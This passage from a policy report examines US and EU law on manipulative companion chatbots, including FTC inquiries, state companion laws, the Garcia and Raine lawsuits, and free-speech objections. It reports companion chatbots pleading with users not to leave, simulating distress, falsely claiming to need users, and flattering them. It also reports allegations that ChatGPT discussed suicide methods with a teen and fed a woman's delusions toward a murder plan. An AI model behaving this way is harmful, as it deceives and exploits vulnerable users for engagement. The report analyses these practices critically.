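Marta's case is harder. Her companion's claim to need her is false, but the company would reply that a reasonable adult knows she is talking to software. Hinting that the companion has more to tell her, when it doesn't, looks more like ordinary deception. Unfairness is difficult to show because she could have closed the app and, under FTC policy, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The case would be stronger if staying cost her money, or if she were a child, since the FTC would then ask what would mislead a child.

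The FTC's largest case about dark patterns also centered on money. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without clear consent and made cancelling difficult. The case relied on a specific law about online subscriptions, and no comparable federal law covers how chatbots respond when users say goodbye.

### What came of the FTC's questions about companions

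In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet (Google's owner), Character Technologies (which ran Character.AI), Instagram, Meta (Instagram's owner), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do to protect children.

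Answers to these questions could provide much of the evidence that outsiders lack. Internal tests might show, for example, whether a company knew that its characters begged users to stay and kept the behaviour because it worked. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published any findings from them. An earlier FTC study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024.

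The FTC has since opened a separate investigation, which an official confirmed on 30 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by two broadcasters, says the investigation concerns whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* connects the subpoenas with safety incidents. The FTC has not described in detail the conduct it is examining, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers engagement or flattery.

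### Companion laws in California and New York

States have acted faster than Congress. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, took effect in January 2026.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that it is AI | Required if a reasonable person could be misled, and always for users the company knows are minors | Required for everyone at the start and every three hours |
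| Breaks | A reminder every three hours for known minors | No rule |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol for detecting signs of risk and referring users to crisis services |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to protect known minors | No rule |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

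An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging people to use them more and from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that Skinner tested on pigeons and Eyal recommended to designers. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill.

The California and New York laws allow a chatbot app to plead with a user every night not to leave, provided that it meets their rules on disclosure and suicide. Even a thirteen-year-old would get only a reminder every three hours, while the tactics used when someone says goodbye work within seconds. Neither law addresses covert selling, and California's excludes chatbots used only for customer service.

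The reminders may also do little about attachment, since most companion users already know they are talking to software. The rules on suicide seem more useful, because Chai was not making suicide-related referrals when Australia's regulator examined it.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, lists manipulative techniques that companies must keep companion chatbots from using on minors, including simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation. Marta's companion does almost exactly this, but the bill would protect her only if she were under 18. Connecticut also has a law, SB 5. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the California, New York and Connecticut laws together leave companion companies less room to operate, and that California's lets people sue without waiting for a regulator.

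The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed officials to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. It also asked them to propose a national law, but exempted child safety from that law. State rules that protect children are therefore politically safer than rules that protect adults.

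### Garcia, Raine and whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. Garcia argued that the app was a defective product, that the company had been negligent and failed to warn of the dangers, and that it had broken Florida's law on unfair and deceptive practices.

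To win a product liability claim, a plaintiff has to show that a product's design was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't always have to prove that the company was careless. Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, so a reader usually can't bring such a claim over the plot of a novel. Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' conversations as free speech.

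In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as missing safeguards, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. However, she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, so the First Amendment could have come up again later.

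The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling came from one trial court at an early stage and does not bind other judges. It separates a chatbot's design, such as a missing age check, from what the chatbot says, such as "please don't leave." The reward signal used in engagement training is a design choice that makes such sentences more likely, and courts will still have to decide which category it belongs to.

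The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They argue that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They blame design choices in GPT-4o, including its memory, humanlike empathy and flattery. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. In October 2025 they added an allegation that OpenAI had knowingly weakened its safeguards to increase engagement.

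OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides may be describing the conversations accurately, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in between. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict or settled whether ChatGPT's output is a product or protected speech.

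California's AB 316 now prevents OpenAI and other companies that developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This matters for manipulation that emerges from training without anyone having designed it. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when someone was already in distress.

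On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The same week, the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A later lawsuit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that OpenAI put engagement before safety and that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband, then helped her plan to murder him.

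These are allegations, and many of the lawsuits may settle before a court tests them. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against AI companion companies. Settlements compensate families sooner but leave the legal questions open.

### Objections to regulating chatbot design

The most serious objection to such laws in the United States is that they restrict free speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, holding that games are protected speech. A companion character is arguably interactive fiction, so a law that forbids it to sound sad when the user leaves would regulate the content of fiction.

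This objection would give the travel website little help, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. For companion chatbots, lawmakers can reduce the problem by regulating training goals or default settings instead of particular sentences. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, but it blocked a rule about hiding "like" counts. So some design rules may survive, but lawyers cannot yet predict which. A rule that let adults choose a clingy character would be easier to defend than one that banned such characters.

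Vague definitions are a problem in Europe too. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company is supposed to predict that. A child who confides in a companion every day may be fine, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Dependency can also grow over months of individually harmless messages, which pre-release testing would miss.

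Supporters of regulation reply that the present law is no clearer. In March 2026 a coalition of 86 campaign groups and more than 100 academics argued that binding EU rules on dark patterns and addictive design would increase legal certainty, according to MLex's *EU digital fairness law should tackle dark patterns, addictive design, groups say* (2026). This argument is more convincing for rules that list specific practices than for rules that use a word like "dependency", because an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and count how often it pleads with the user to stay, as De Freitas and colleagues did. However, companies can switch to tactics that are not listed, which is a good reason to let the Commission update the list in the Digital Fairness Act.

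Rules could also remove features that help people. Under the KIDS Act, chatbots could not by default reuse what a minor told them in earlier conversations. This would make a companion less absorbing, but also less able to comfort a child about yesterday's argument. The proposal makes an exception where memory is necessary for safety, for example when a child mentioned suicide the night before. As Roeingh points out, the proposal targets design that turns companionship into dependency, not companionship itself. A ban on pleading would also not necessarily take away the relief from loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues found.

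Companies also complain about the cost of compliance. U.S. state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works for a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, warns that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The law firm Goodwin (2025) similarly describes EU digital rules as increasingly burdensome for small and medium-sized businesses.

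A patchwork of different laws is a better argument for one national law than for no law, and the Digital Fairness Act would replace 27 national versions of the old directive with a single regulation. Strict rules may protect large companies from new rivals, because large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more customers. To address this, the KIDS Act exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring their chatbots after release, but they must still assess the risks beforehand. Headcount would be a poor basis for exemptions, though, since Chai serves more than a million people a day with a team of around 15.
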